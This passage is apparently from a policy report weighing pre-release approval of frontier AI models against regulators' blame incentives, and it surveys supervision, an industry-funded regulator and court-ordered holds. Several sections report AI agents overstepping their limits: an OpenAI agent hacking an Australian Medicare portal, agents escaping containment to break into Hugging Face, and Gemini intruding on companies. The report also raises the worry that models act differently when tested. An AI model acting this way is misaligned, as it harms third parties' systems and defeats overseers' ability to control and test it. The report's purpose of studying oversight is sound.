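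Model approval depends on the regulator being able to define the product, identify the firms, measure the risks, see the tests and enforce its limits. The law itself partly creates these conditions. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met them all, though they thought it might later, and some of the facts have changed since.

#### A definable product

Unlike a drug molecule, a model can change after approval. Developers and customers can train it further or connect it to software that lets it act alone, and either change can alter the risk. Regulators have to decide which changes make a new product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ mainly in their safeguards, could count as one product or two. When Anthropic added a filter to Fable in June, a strict regulator might have treated the result as a new product and delayed the security fix for review.

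The US government has since adopted a narrower definition, based on the classified cyber test in the 2026 executive order. This definition is clearer than a general description of powerful models, but it could miss a model that is dangerous in some other way.

A more serious problem is that models can do harm before release. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug endangers few people, while an unreleased model can be stolen or copied. In the incidents of 2026, unreleased models also broke into other organisations' systems during their developers' tests. An approver that acted only at release would have had no say in those tests. The FDA requires a company to get permission before it gives an experimental drug to people, and an AI approver would need a similar requirement for risky training and tests.

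#### Identifiable firms

The leading developers were well known in 2024 and still are. The European AI Office wrote to a little over 30 developers in August, a manageable number for a regulator. The publicly known break-ins also involved well-known developers. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies, and that Google had until then been one of the few labs with no security lapse to disclose.

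But the firms that put models to use are much harder to list. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and offer it to customers. In medicine, licensed doctors and the threat of lawsuits restrain how a drug is used after approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

#### Measurable risks

Drug reviewers know that a new medicine may damage the liver, and they have standard ways to measure that damage. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell worry about harms whose probability nobody can estimate, and about harms nobody has thought of. They compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests regulators use on banks. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 crisis, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

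Cyber ability is now much easier to measure. When the British institute reports that a model broke into the same network in all 12 attempts, the result is as clear as those of many drug trials. How often a model will do harm that nobody asked for is much less certain. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI found the Australian break-in by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". So the large samples that Carpenter and Ezell thought were missing exist, but only AI developers have them.

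A model could pass a very large number of tests and still cause many accidents in use. If testers see no break-in during *n* independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. With three million clean runs, that limit would be one in a million. If customers then gave the model a billion tasks, a rate just under the limit would still mean nearly 1,000 break-ins. The calculation also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which nobody can yet take for granted.

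#### Observable tests

The FDA sees drug trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company. Hospitals, universities and outside statisticians take part in the trials, so a company would find it hard to hide one altogether. Bank supervisors see even more. Carpenter and Ezell cite a figure of over 60,000 bank examiners across American government agencies in 2022.

Nobody outside OpenAI could watch its agents in June 2026. OpenAI says it learned of the Australian break-in only in August, and it took about another month to tell the agency concerned, in an email that arrived 83 days after the break-in. European officials can now demand the company's records and the model itself, which is an advance on 2024, but the AI Office has few people to examine them.

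#### Enforceable limits

Carpenter and Ezell thought the two greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI were enforcement and, perhaps more importantly, the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk. Enforcement against large American companies now looks easier, because one letter from the Commerce Department took two leading models off the market within hours.

That worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. A regulator cannot recall an open-weight model, and foreign developers may ignore the regulator. In May the US testing centre estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier. If that gap holds and a regulator blocks an American model for longer than eight months, attackers will be able to download a similar model while law-abiding customers still cannot use the American one.

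But rivalry between countries does not always lower standards. European drug regulators once accepted weaker trials and shorter summaries of the data than the FDA did. As Carpenter and Ezell recount, Europe moved towards the stricter American approach, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter. An AI developer that wants to sell in several large markets could face similar pressure to meet the strictest standard.

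### Why an AI approver might be too cautious

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon softened this position, but the remark prompted two useful critiques of mandatory approval.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that officials escape blame for an "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting for good drugs. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug known as a beta blocker. The essay says the FDA approved it in 1968, three years after Europe did, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. It cites experts who estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

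Two features of AI could make the bias worse. A drug treats one disease, but a model has uses across the whole economy, so delaying it affects hospitals, programmers and fraud investigators at once. Models also often last only 10 to 15 months, according to the essay, in which case a three-month review would take up 20–30% of a model's useful life. A two-year review takes up only about 7% of the life of a drug that patients use for 30 years.

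An agency that approves AI models would also always have a reason to wait. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, waiting becomes less valuable as evidence accumulates. But if officials cannot list everything an AI model might do wrong, there will always be another test they could have ordered. A new agency would have no record of success to weigh against its first disaster, so its staff would have a strong reason to order that test. Such tests could slow developers badly even if the agency answered every application on time, just as most of the cost of drug regulation comes from the trials that companies run before the FDA decides.

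In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, adds that a permit turns technical decisions into political ones. He asks how Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department would have gone if the government could easily have held up all the company's models. Weeks later the Commerce Department stopped two of them, though the dispute was probably not the main reason. Castro also notes that FAA reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

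The weakest part of this case is the assumption that nobody will notice the delay. Fable's users noticed at once when it disappeared, and the American holds of 2026 were far shorter than the wait for propranolol. The drug example is also not clear-cut, because practolol, another beta blocker, damaged patients' eyes in Britain. If foreign developers would carry on regardless, as Castro argues, strict approval would have less benefit, but this does not show that officials would be strict and could just as well make them lenient.

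### Why an AI approver might be too lenient

An approver would need developers' help with almost everything. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, written in the prime minister's department after the Medicare breach, accepts that developers know most about what their models can do. It recommends secondments and staff exchanges with frontier AI companies. It also recommends that the government keep encouraging those companies to set up research in Australia, so that it has more influence over them. The companies would gain influence over the government too, because they could threaten to close their Australian laboratories.

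The FDA also depends on drug companies for evidence, but it has many applicants, and few of them could do without the American market. An AI approver might deal regularly with only half a dozen companies. Refusing one of them could lose the country a large investment and deprive its government of the tools that protect its own computers. A smaller country has even less leverage, since a developer could release its model there last.

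National rivalry makes refusing to approve a model look unpatriotic. American officials have publicly committed themselves to winning a race in AI, and critics could cite every month of review as evidence that they were losing it. Drug reviewers don't face this pressure. If a German company is first with a cancer drug, American patients can still take it and nobody thinks the country is less safe.

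The harms may also be invisible. Suppose a country has 3 million frauds a year, and the number normally rises or falls by 5%, or 150,000. If a new model makes fraud 1% more common, it creates 30,000 extra victims, but the increase is too small to distinguish from the usual variation. None of the victims can show that the model was responsible, and criminals have probably used several companies' models. The officials who approved the model would never hear from these victims, but they would certainly have heard from the developer if they had refused.

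Governments can be tougher on important companies than this case implies, as Anthropic found in June. Officials can also use national rivalry to justify strictness, as they did when they worried about foreign access to Mythos.

The two arguments are mostly about different harms. A cyberattack is sudden, and investigators may trace it to a model, so an official who has just received a warning about an attack has good reason to be too strict. A slow rise in fraud gives the same official almost no reason to act, so one approver could easily be too strict about cyberattacks and too lenient about fraud in the same week.

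### What officials did after the 2026 break-ins

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company reported the hack on 10 September in an email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours.

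Information Age used nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament, to reconstruct what followed. News of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready to. Few documents in the eight cases show so plainly that officials were thinking about how an event would look, although they were worried about the timing of an announcement and not a decision about safety.

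Ministers responded severely once the breach was public. *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says* (Combs, 2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's first reaction. Within days, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response to it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 10 November, less than seven weeks after the news broke, Albanese announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator.

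According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator would be able to fine companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. On compulsory reporting, ministers promised more than their own review had asked for, since officials had recommended only that the government "consider" it. But when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

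Ministers also protected the government's own reputation. The review found that incident procedures were not designed for an incident of this kind, yet the deputy prime minister said the responsible agencies were "among the best in the world at what they do". Albanese called Australia the "first mover" in this field, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), but the European Union could already fine developers.

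Albanese described the direct effects of the breach as minor, so the reaction supports the idea that politicians respond more to how visible and traceable a harm is than to its size. But the breach was not the only cause. In December 2025 the industry minister had said the national AI plan focused on capturing economic opportunities, as well as keeping people safe (Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025) covered its release). By September the government was already talking tougher and preparing AI laws for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). A technology lawyer quoted there thought ministers had decided that local concern about such risks favoured action, whatever the US government's view. The breach probably strengthened a law that was already planned.

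The American reaction to similar events was much weaker. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the White House monitored the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, that the incident had exposed deep flaws in the labs' security and in how governments oversee AI. Politicians of both parties criticised the administration for doing so little, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*.

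A month earlier, the same administration had banned two models because of a warning, before anyone had reported an attack using them. If visible harm alone drove officials, the July break-in should have produced the stronger response. One explanation is that nobody in government had agreed to the test in which OpenAI's agents escaped, so no official would be blamed for it. Political ties to the industry would also explain the weaker response. The victim may also matter, since Australian ministers had to explain an intrusion into a public health system, while Hugging Face is a private company. Australia also has no leading AI developer to protect.

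So far the break-ins have changed what officials promise more than what developers are allowed to do. Australia's regulator does not exist yet, and it will resemble a bank supervisor more than the FDA, since nothing ministers have announced would let it veto releases. American drug regulation began in much the same way. The 1906 law let officials remove dangerous products from sale, but companies did not have to submit new drugs for review before selling them until three decades later, after further crises.

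### Five forecasts

The older cases support some forecasts about how a regulator would behave if a country required official approval before a company could release a frontier model. Outsiders could tell if any of these forecasts turned out to be wrong.

#### Strictness will follow a traceable disaster and then fade

Before any disaster, companies will complain about delay and few people will complain about risk, so the approver will let most models through. After a disaster that people can trace to a model it approved, it will become much stricter for a year or two and then relax. The FAA behaved this way with Boeing. It responded slowly in 2018, grounded planes overnight in 2024, and then gradually returned Boeing's powers. The Australian reaction was similar, although no official had approved that agent.

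Silicon Valley Bank fits the pattern least well, because supervision loosened within about two years of its failure. The forecast would fail if an approver regularly refused models before anything had gone wrong, or if review times and refusals for similar models barely changed in the year after a traceable disaster.

#### The approver will be slow to restrict what it has approved

Restricting an approved model means admitting a mistake, unless officials can show that the company misled them. The FAA grounded the MAX later than other regulators that had relied on the FAA's work, the FDA was slow to change the Vioxx label, and bank examiners hesitated to overturn a recent rating. The Boeing 787 does not fit this pattern, because the FAA had certified it but still grounded it within days.

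Comparing countries would be a good test of this forecast. Suppose one country reviews a model thoroughly and several others accept its decision. The forecast would be wrong if the reviewing country were usually as quick as the others to restrict the model when new evidence appeared.

#### Sudden harms will get more attention than gradual ones of the same size

An approver will probably demand a great deal of evidence about hacking and weapons, and much less about fraud or bad medical advice. The contrast between thalidomide and Vioxx supports this forecast, and so does the 2026 executive order, whose benchmark covers only cyberattacks.

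The European AI Office is the main exception, because it also asked about copyright and training data in its first letters, and nobody associates those subjects with a sudden disaster. Copyright owners, however, are well organised, unlike most fraud victims. The forecast would be refuted if an approver delayed a model mainly because it was likely to make some common harm slightly more common, and did so before the press had taken up the subject.

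#### A deadline will produce hurried approvals

If a regulator has 90 days to review an AI model and is penalized for missing the deadline, it will probably approve an unusual number of models in the last two weeks, and those models will probably cause more problems after approval than the others. Studies of the FDA's review deadlines make this the best-supported forecast.

GPT-5.6 fits this pattern less well. OpenAI released it to the public 13 days after its preview began, although the executive order would have allowed a longer hold. But the order carried no penalty for lateness, and the company was frustrated and pressing for a decision. Deadlines would matter less for AI than for drugs if an approver's decisions were spread evenly over the review period, or if the models it cleared at the last minute caused no more incidents than others.

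#### Elections will move standards more than accidents do

If a president or minister can dismiss the head of the approving body at will, the body's standards will depend heavily on who is in office. Bank supervision changed direction with a new vice chair, administration officials restricted what the US testing centre could publish, and companies' complaints to the White House helped end an FDA commissioner's tenure.

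The FDA after 1962 is the strongest counterexample, since it kept requiring controlled trials under presidents of both parties. But it had a clear law and public admiration behind it, and a new body that approves AI models might have neither. The forecast would be wrong if that body kept requiring the same evidence and rejecting about the same share of comparable models even after a party took power that had campaigned to change the body's policy.

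## Rules and structures that change what regulators are blamed for

A legislature that creates a regulator for frontier AI also decides what the regulator must publish, how long it may take to make decisions, and who investigates when a model causes harm. These choices affect which mistakes people notice and whom they blame. Other industries have tried most of the designs discussed here. But none of the British, American or European bodies described earlier runs a formal approval system for frontier models, so the evidence for AI is indirect.

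### Publishing the regulator's record

The law could require a regulator to publish which models it reviewed, which tests it ran, what flaws it found and what went wrong after release. Careless officials would then risk their reputations before a disaster as well as after one.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory to work out when this would make regulators stricter. In the model, users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Members of each group copy their most successful peers.

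Users gain from a safe system, and gain less or even lose from an unsafe one. Developers earn money when users adopt their system, but safety costs extra, and a strict regulator fines those who skip it. The regulator receives funding *b* each time a user adopts a system. Strict enforcement costs it *c*, and punishing a developer costs a further *v*. If *x* is the share of users who trust AI and *y* the share of developers who comply, a strict regulator does better than a lax one by

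−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

A regulator always does worse by being strict, because a lax one gets the same funding for less work. Raising the fine on developers doesn't help, since nobody enforces it.

A government could pay regulators a reward *r* for each unsafe developer they catch, which changes the difference to −*c* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*). But if every developer complied, *y* would be 1, there would be no one to catch, and the regulator would again save *c* by doing nothing. Alalawi and colleagues found that rewards produce some safe development and some trust, as long as the AI is not too risky for users.

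The third version makes regulators' past performance public, and users trust an AI system only if its regulator has a good record. A lax regulator now loses its funding too, so the difference becomes

*bx* − *c* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*)

When every user trusts and every developer complies, a strict regulator's advantage is *b* − *c*, the funding that strict oversight protects minus the cost of enforcement. Strict oversight therefore lasts only if enforcement costs less than that funding. If the funding is 4, a strict regulator comes out 3.5 ahead when enforcement costs 0.5, but 1 behind when it costs 5.

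A regulator funded from taxes would not lose money when people stopped trusting AI, so a bad record would have to hurt it in some other way, such as by angering legislators. The model also assumes that unsafe AI harms only its users. But in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a health insurance portal used by Australians, who could not have protected themselves by distrusting the agent.

The public would also be slow to recognize a lax regulator if it knew only which approved models had caused disasters. Suppose 1% of the models a strict regulator approves cause a disaster, compared with 3% for a lax one, and the public initially thinks the two types are equally likely. After ten approvals without a disaster, the chance that the regulator is strict has risen only from 50% to 55%. The public could learn more from details of the regulator's tests, although officials might then pad the record with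 trivial findings.

### Adding journalists and language models

Few users will read test reports, so *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, such as journalists, who advise users. A commentator can pay to investigate or simply guess. A correct recommendation raises the commentator's reputation by *g*, and a wrong one lowers it by *l*. If guesses are wrong with probability *q*, investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than *q*(*g* + *l*).

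With *g* and *l* both at 10, investigating is worth 10 to a commentator whose guesses are wrong half the time, but only 2 to one whose guesses are wrong a tenth of the time. Journalists therefore have the least reason to check a regulator that everyone already believes is good. Bertelli and Busuioc made a similar point about legislators.

The regulator's incentives also depend on whom the journalists investigate. If journalists reliably expose unsafe developers, users avoid those products whether or not the regulator does its job, and the regulator saves money by being lax. If they expose lax regulators instead, being strict can benefit the regulator. Reporting on developers is still useful where there is no official regulator, and Balabanova and colleagues call it a "soft" form of regulation.

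In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the user, the developer and the regulator. The agents generally trusted and cooperated less than the theory predicted. In single-round games, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o trusted, enforced and complied more when users could see the regulator's reputation, but agents based on Mistral Large still showed little trust. The researchers concluded from all the tests that conditional trust could make cooperation worse.

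Both language models are now old, and the difference between them suggests that the results depend heavily on which model is used. None of the three studies observed a real agency. They show which incentives would have to be in place for publication to work. The cost condition is the most useful result, because skilled AI testers are expensive.

### Deadlines with a way to extend them

A review deadline makes delay visible and gives officials a reason to avoid it. The FDA's deadlines did this, but they also produced a cluster of approvals just before the deadline, and those drugs later had more safety problems.

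What regulators can be blamed for depends heavily on what happens when a review deadline passes. If the model is cleared automatically, officials can let it through without formally approving it, as they could with new drugs in the United States before 1962. Automatic refusal lets them block a model without formally rejecting it. A third option is to let the regulator extend the review if it publishes a reason.

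Suppose one test is unfinished on the day of the deadline, and there is a 4% chance that it would find a flaw for which the agency would later take 100 units of blame. Approving the model without finishing the test would bring officials 4 units of blame on average. If missing the deadline would bring 10, they will approve the model. If they can get two more weeks by publishing an explanation that brings 1, they will finish the test.

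Extensions could become routine, particularly if every agency letter gives the same vague reason. A limit of one extension per model would help. Even a two-week extension takes up about 4% of the useful life of a model that lasts a year, so an agency that extended every review would noticeably reduce the time models are in use.

### Outside advisory panels

A panel of outside experts that votes in public gives officials somebody to share the blame with. Officials can cite the panel's support when they are afraid to approve a good model, and its objections when they are under pressure to approve a bad one.

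The FDA's experience suggests that advisory panels protect the agency more reliably than they protect patients. Congress was less likely to hold hearings about the FDA's failures when the agency had consulted its advisers, but the agency could still ignore their advice, as it did when it approved Aduhelm. An AI regulator would find it harder to use a panel to avoid blame if the panel could see all the test results and choose its own questions. The regulator could also be required to publish its reasons whenever it departed from the panel's advice.

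The European AI Office already has a scientific panel that contributes questions to its inquiries, but the panel does not vote on releases. A panel that did vote would be hard to staff, since many of the best-qualified people work for developers or hope to. Its members would also have reputations to protect, and could easily ask for one more study each time, which would make an over-cautious regulator even slower.

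### Published estimates of the cost of delay

A rule could require officials who withhold a model to publish an estimate of what the public loses from each week of delay. In the first section's hypothetical, officials should have withheld a model if the chance of harm was at least 9%, but officials who were blamed for only a fifth of the loss from delay withheld it at 2%. If published estimates raised that share to four-fifths, their threshold would rise to about 7%.

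There is little direct evidence that this works. Peltzman's estimate of the drugs lost to the 1962 amendments gave the FDA's critics a figure to cite, but it came from an outsider a decade later and was disputed. An estimate made during an AI review would rely on the developer's sales forecasts, which the developer would have a strong incentive to inflate.

Publishing only the losses from delay could also make a lenient regulator even more lenient. Officials who hear constantly from developers, and never from the victims of a slow rise in fraud, already give those losses too much weight. They would need to publish an estimate of the harm from release as well, including harms that nobody could trace to a particular model.

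### Separate accident investigators

In US aviation, the FAA makes and enforces the rules, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Congress made the board fully independent of the transportation department in the 1970s. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. Because it certifies nothing, it has no earlier approval to defend. After the January 2024 door plug accident, it blamed Boeing's poor training and oversight of factory workers and listed the FAA's ineffective audits as a contributing cause.

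Regulators who investigate themselves have an obvious reason to be lenient. The Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank was unusually frank, but the official who led it had an interest in which policies were blamed. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic both had something to lose when they investigated Mythos 5's attacks on real people, and they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. An independent board with access to the logs might have settled the disagreement.

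A regulator has less to gain by defending a bad decision if it knows that someone else will investigate and report on it. This should make officials quicker to restrict an AI model they have approved, although the FAA was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX even though it faced scrutiny from the NTSB.

An AI board would have to compete with the regulator for the same scarce experts, and it would depend on developers to keep good records. Developers might also report fewer incidents if they thought the findings would be used against them. American aviation law reduces that problem by keeping the aviation board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A bigger limit is that the board could act only after an identifiable accident, so it would do nothing about a harm such as a 1% rise in fraud.

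### Continuous supervision

The designs described so far could be added to almost any regulator. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes a specific kind of regulator, modelled partly on bank supervision. The law would require companies to accept supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at every level.

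Regulators would begin with regular reports and help good safety practices spread between developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also find out about models that a company uses only internally. This is an advantage over approval at release, because unreleased models were involved in several of the 2026 break-ins.

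Like bank supervisors, officials who oversee frontier AI developers would mainly risk blame for knowing about a problem and doing nothing. That risk should encourage them to act, but only if they expect outsiders to see their files. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners who expected their files to stay secret kept gathering evidence until the bank failed.

Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential to companies, especially when the companies pay much higher salaries, and that wide discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions. Supervisors' access to company secrets would also make them a target for hackers. He thinks careful design and good hiring can keep these risks manageable.

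One such rule could turn an unresolved finding into a formal order after, say, 90 days, unless a named official signed an exception. An official who chose not to act would then be on record for that decision, as one who approves a drug is. The obvious risk is that examiners would stop writing down findings they did not want to enforce.

### An industry-funded regulator

Several proposals in 2026 would have AI companies pay for and help run their own regulator, as American brokers do. Every brokerage firm must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. The SEC, the government's markets regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate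 Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April. Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June, calling it "FARO". *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

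Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on a government version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the new body would answer to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Hassabis had wanted a body running by the end of the year, but by early December there was no public sign that the White House had adopted any version.

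#### Who would take the blame

If a model that this body had cleared did serious harm, ministers could blame the industry for policing itself badly. The industry body could reply that a government agency had approved its rules, and the developer could say that the model had passed the tests. This is roughly what Hood calls an agency strategy, and it might appeal to both politicians and companies.

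Under Thomas's proposal, the government supervisor could write its own rule if the industry body failed to produce an adequate one, and could act directly against a developer. Each developer would have a safety officer who signed off on its tests and could lose a professional licence, so at least one person would be clearly responsible. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, and the president could not dismiss them.

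But a new independent member would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the other independents. Thomas wants this so that companies will respect the people chosen, but it also lets companies keep out anyone with a record of being tough. The independents would owe their seats partly to the companies they oversee, which would make those companies the kind of evaluator that causes problems in Leaver's model.

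Funding raises a similar problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that industry money creates a conflict of interest. Thomas proposes collecting it through a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to stop paying. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power and also develop AI, which weakens this protection.

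#### FINRA's own record

In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, which was responsible for policing them. The SEC then required that organization to put more public members on its board. After missing Madoff's fraud, FINRA set up a whistleblower office.

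The SEC missed Madoff too, so his case is weak evidence on whether a government agency would do better. The odd-eighths scandal is more worrying for AI. Thomas argues that companies will want strict enforcement because each wants its rivals inspected. Nasdaq dealers were also rivals, but they all did better when nobody looked closely. A dozen AI developers that all want faster releases could likewise all benefit from lax enforcement.

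With so few members, on the other hand, journalists and officials could watch each one closely, and a fraudster could not hide among thousands of firms. Thomas also notes that the SEC has reviewed self-regulation several times and concluded that its benefits outweigh its weaknesses. But the SEC has a stake in that conclusion, since it would have to take on FINRA's work if FINRA disappeared. FINRA mostly checks how firms behave, so even a good record would not show that a similar body could decide whether a new technology was safe.

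### A new agency or an existing one

A new agency has no earlier decisions to defend and no other industry to favour, but it also has no staff, no track record and few supporters in the legislature. Setting one up could take years. An existing agency can start sooner, but it keeps its old habits.

In April Thomas wanted Congress to create a new supervising agency, but by July he preferred to build one inside the Commerce Department around CAISI, the department's testing centre. He argues that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a new one would be no better protected from politics than one inside Commerce. The SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulator but lacks the expertise to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Commerce has the testers but has traditionally promoted industry.

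New York has given oversight of large frontier developers to an existing regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires these developers to register with a new office inside the department. The office has opened registration and will oversee reports of safety incidents, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The governor announced the office's first full-time employee only in September, and said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

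The office does not approve models. A separate unit under the attorney general, announced on 17 November, will enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). If a developer reports a danger and no one acts on the report, the office can say that it passed the report on and the attorney general that it arrived too late. But New York's attorney general is elected and gets credit for winning cases, so the unit has a reason to act that bank examiners never had, though it will probably prefer cases that voters have heard of.

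States could also share AI safety reports with each other. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests doing this through a secure system that financial regulators already use. One office would find it harder to ignore a warning that several others had read, unless each assumed that another state was dealing with it.

### Asking a court

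A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, would give judges the power to block models. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, initially for 45 days. No other agency or official could do so, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

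The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would assess developers' models every 180 days and would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

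Federal judges have life tenure, so they have less to fear from a company's complaints or a president's anger than regulators do. They also explain their decisions in public. If the decision had been up to a judge, the Commerce Department could not have removed Fable and Mythos as it did in June, with a letter that gave no details of the danger.

The drawback is that officials would risk a public defeat each time they went to court. For example, an official who gains 10 units of reputation from winning and loses 15 from losing will go to court only if the chance of success is above 60%. Under the draft, the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, which would make winning harder. Officials would probably bring only the clearest cases, and could blame the strict legal test for not bringing the others.

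The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Listing only the harms of blocking tilts the decision towards release, although a judge would presumably consider the model's danger anyway, since it is the reason for the case.

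The evaluators are another weak point. They could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assess, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. American bank regulators faced a similar pressure because banks could choose among them. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require evaluators to be licensed. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

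In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill and that only a few had received the draft. Cimino promised to revise the wording that would override state laws. The draft had no sponsor when it leaked, and by early December there was no public sign that anyone had introduced it.

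A compromise would let an agency take a model off the market for a few days on its own authority, then require it to convince a judge that the hold should continue. Officials could respond to an emergency without first proving their case, and a company would not have to rely on private talks to get its model back. Officials might still use the short hold to punish a company they disliked, since even three days off the market is expensive. Publishing every hold, along with the judge's verdict on it, would make this abuse easier to spot.
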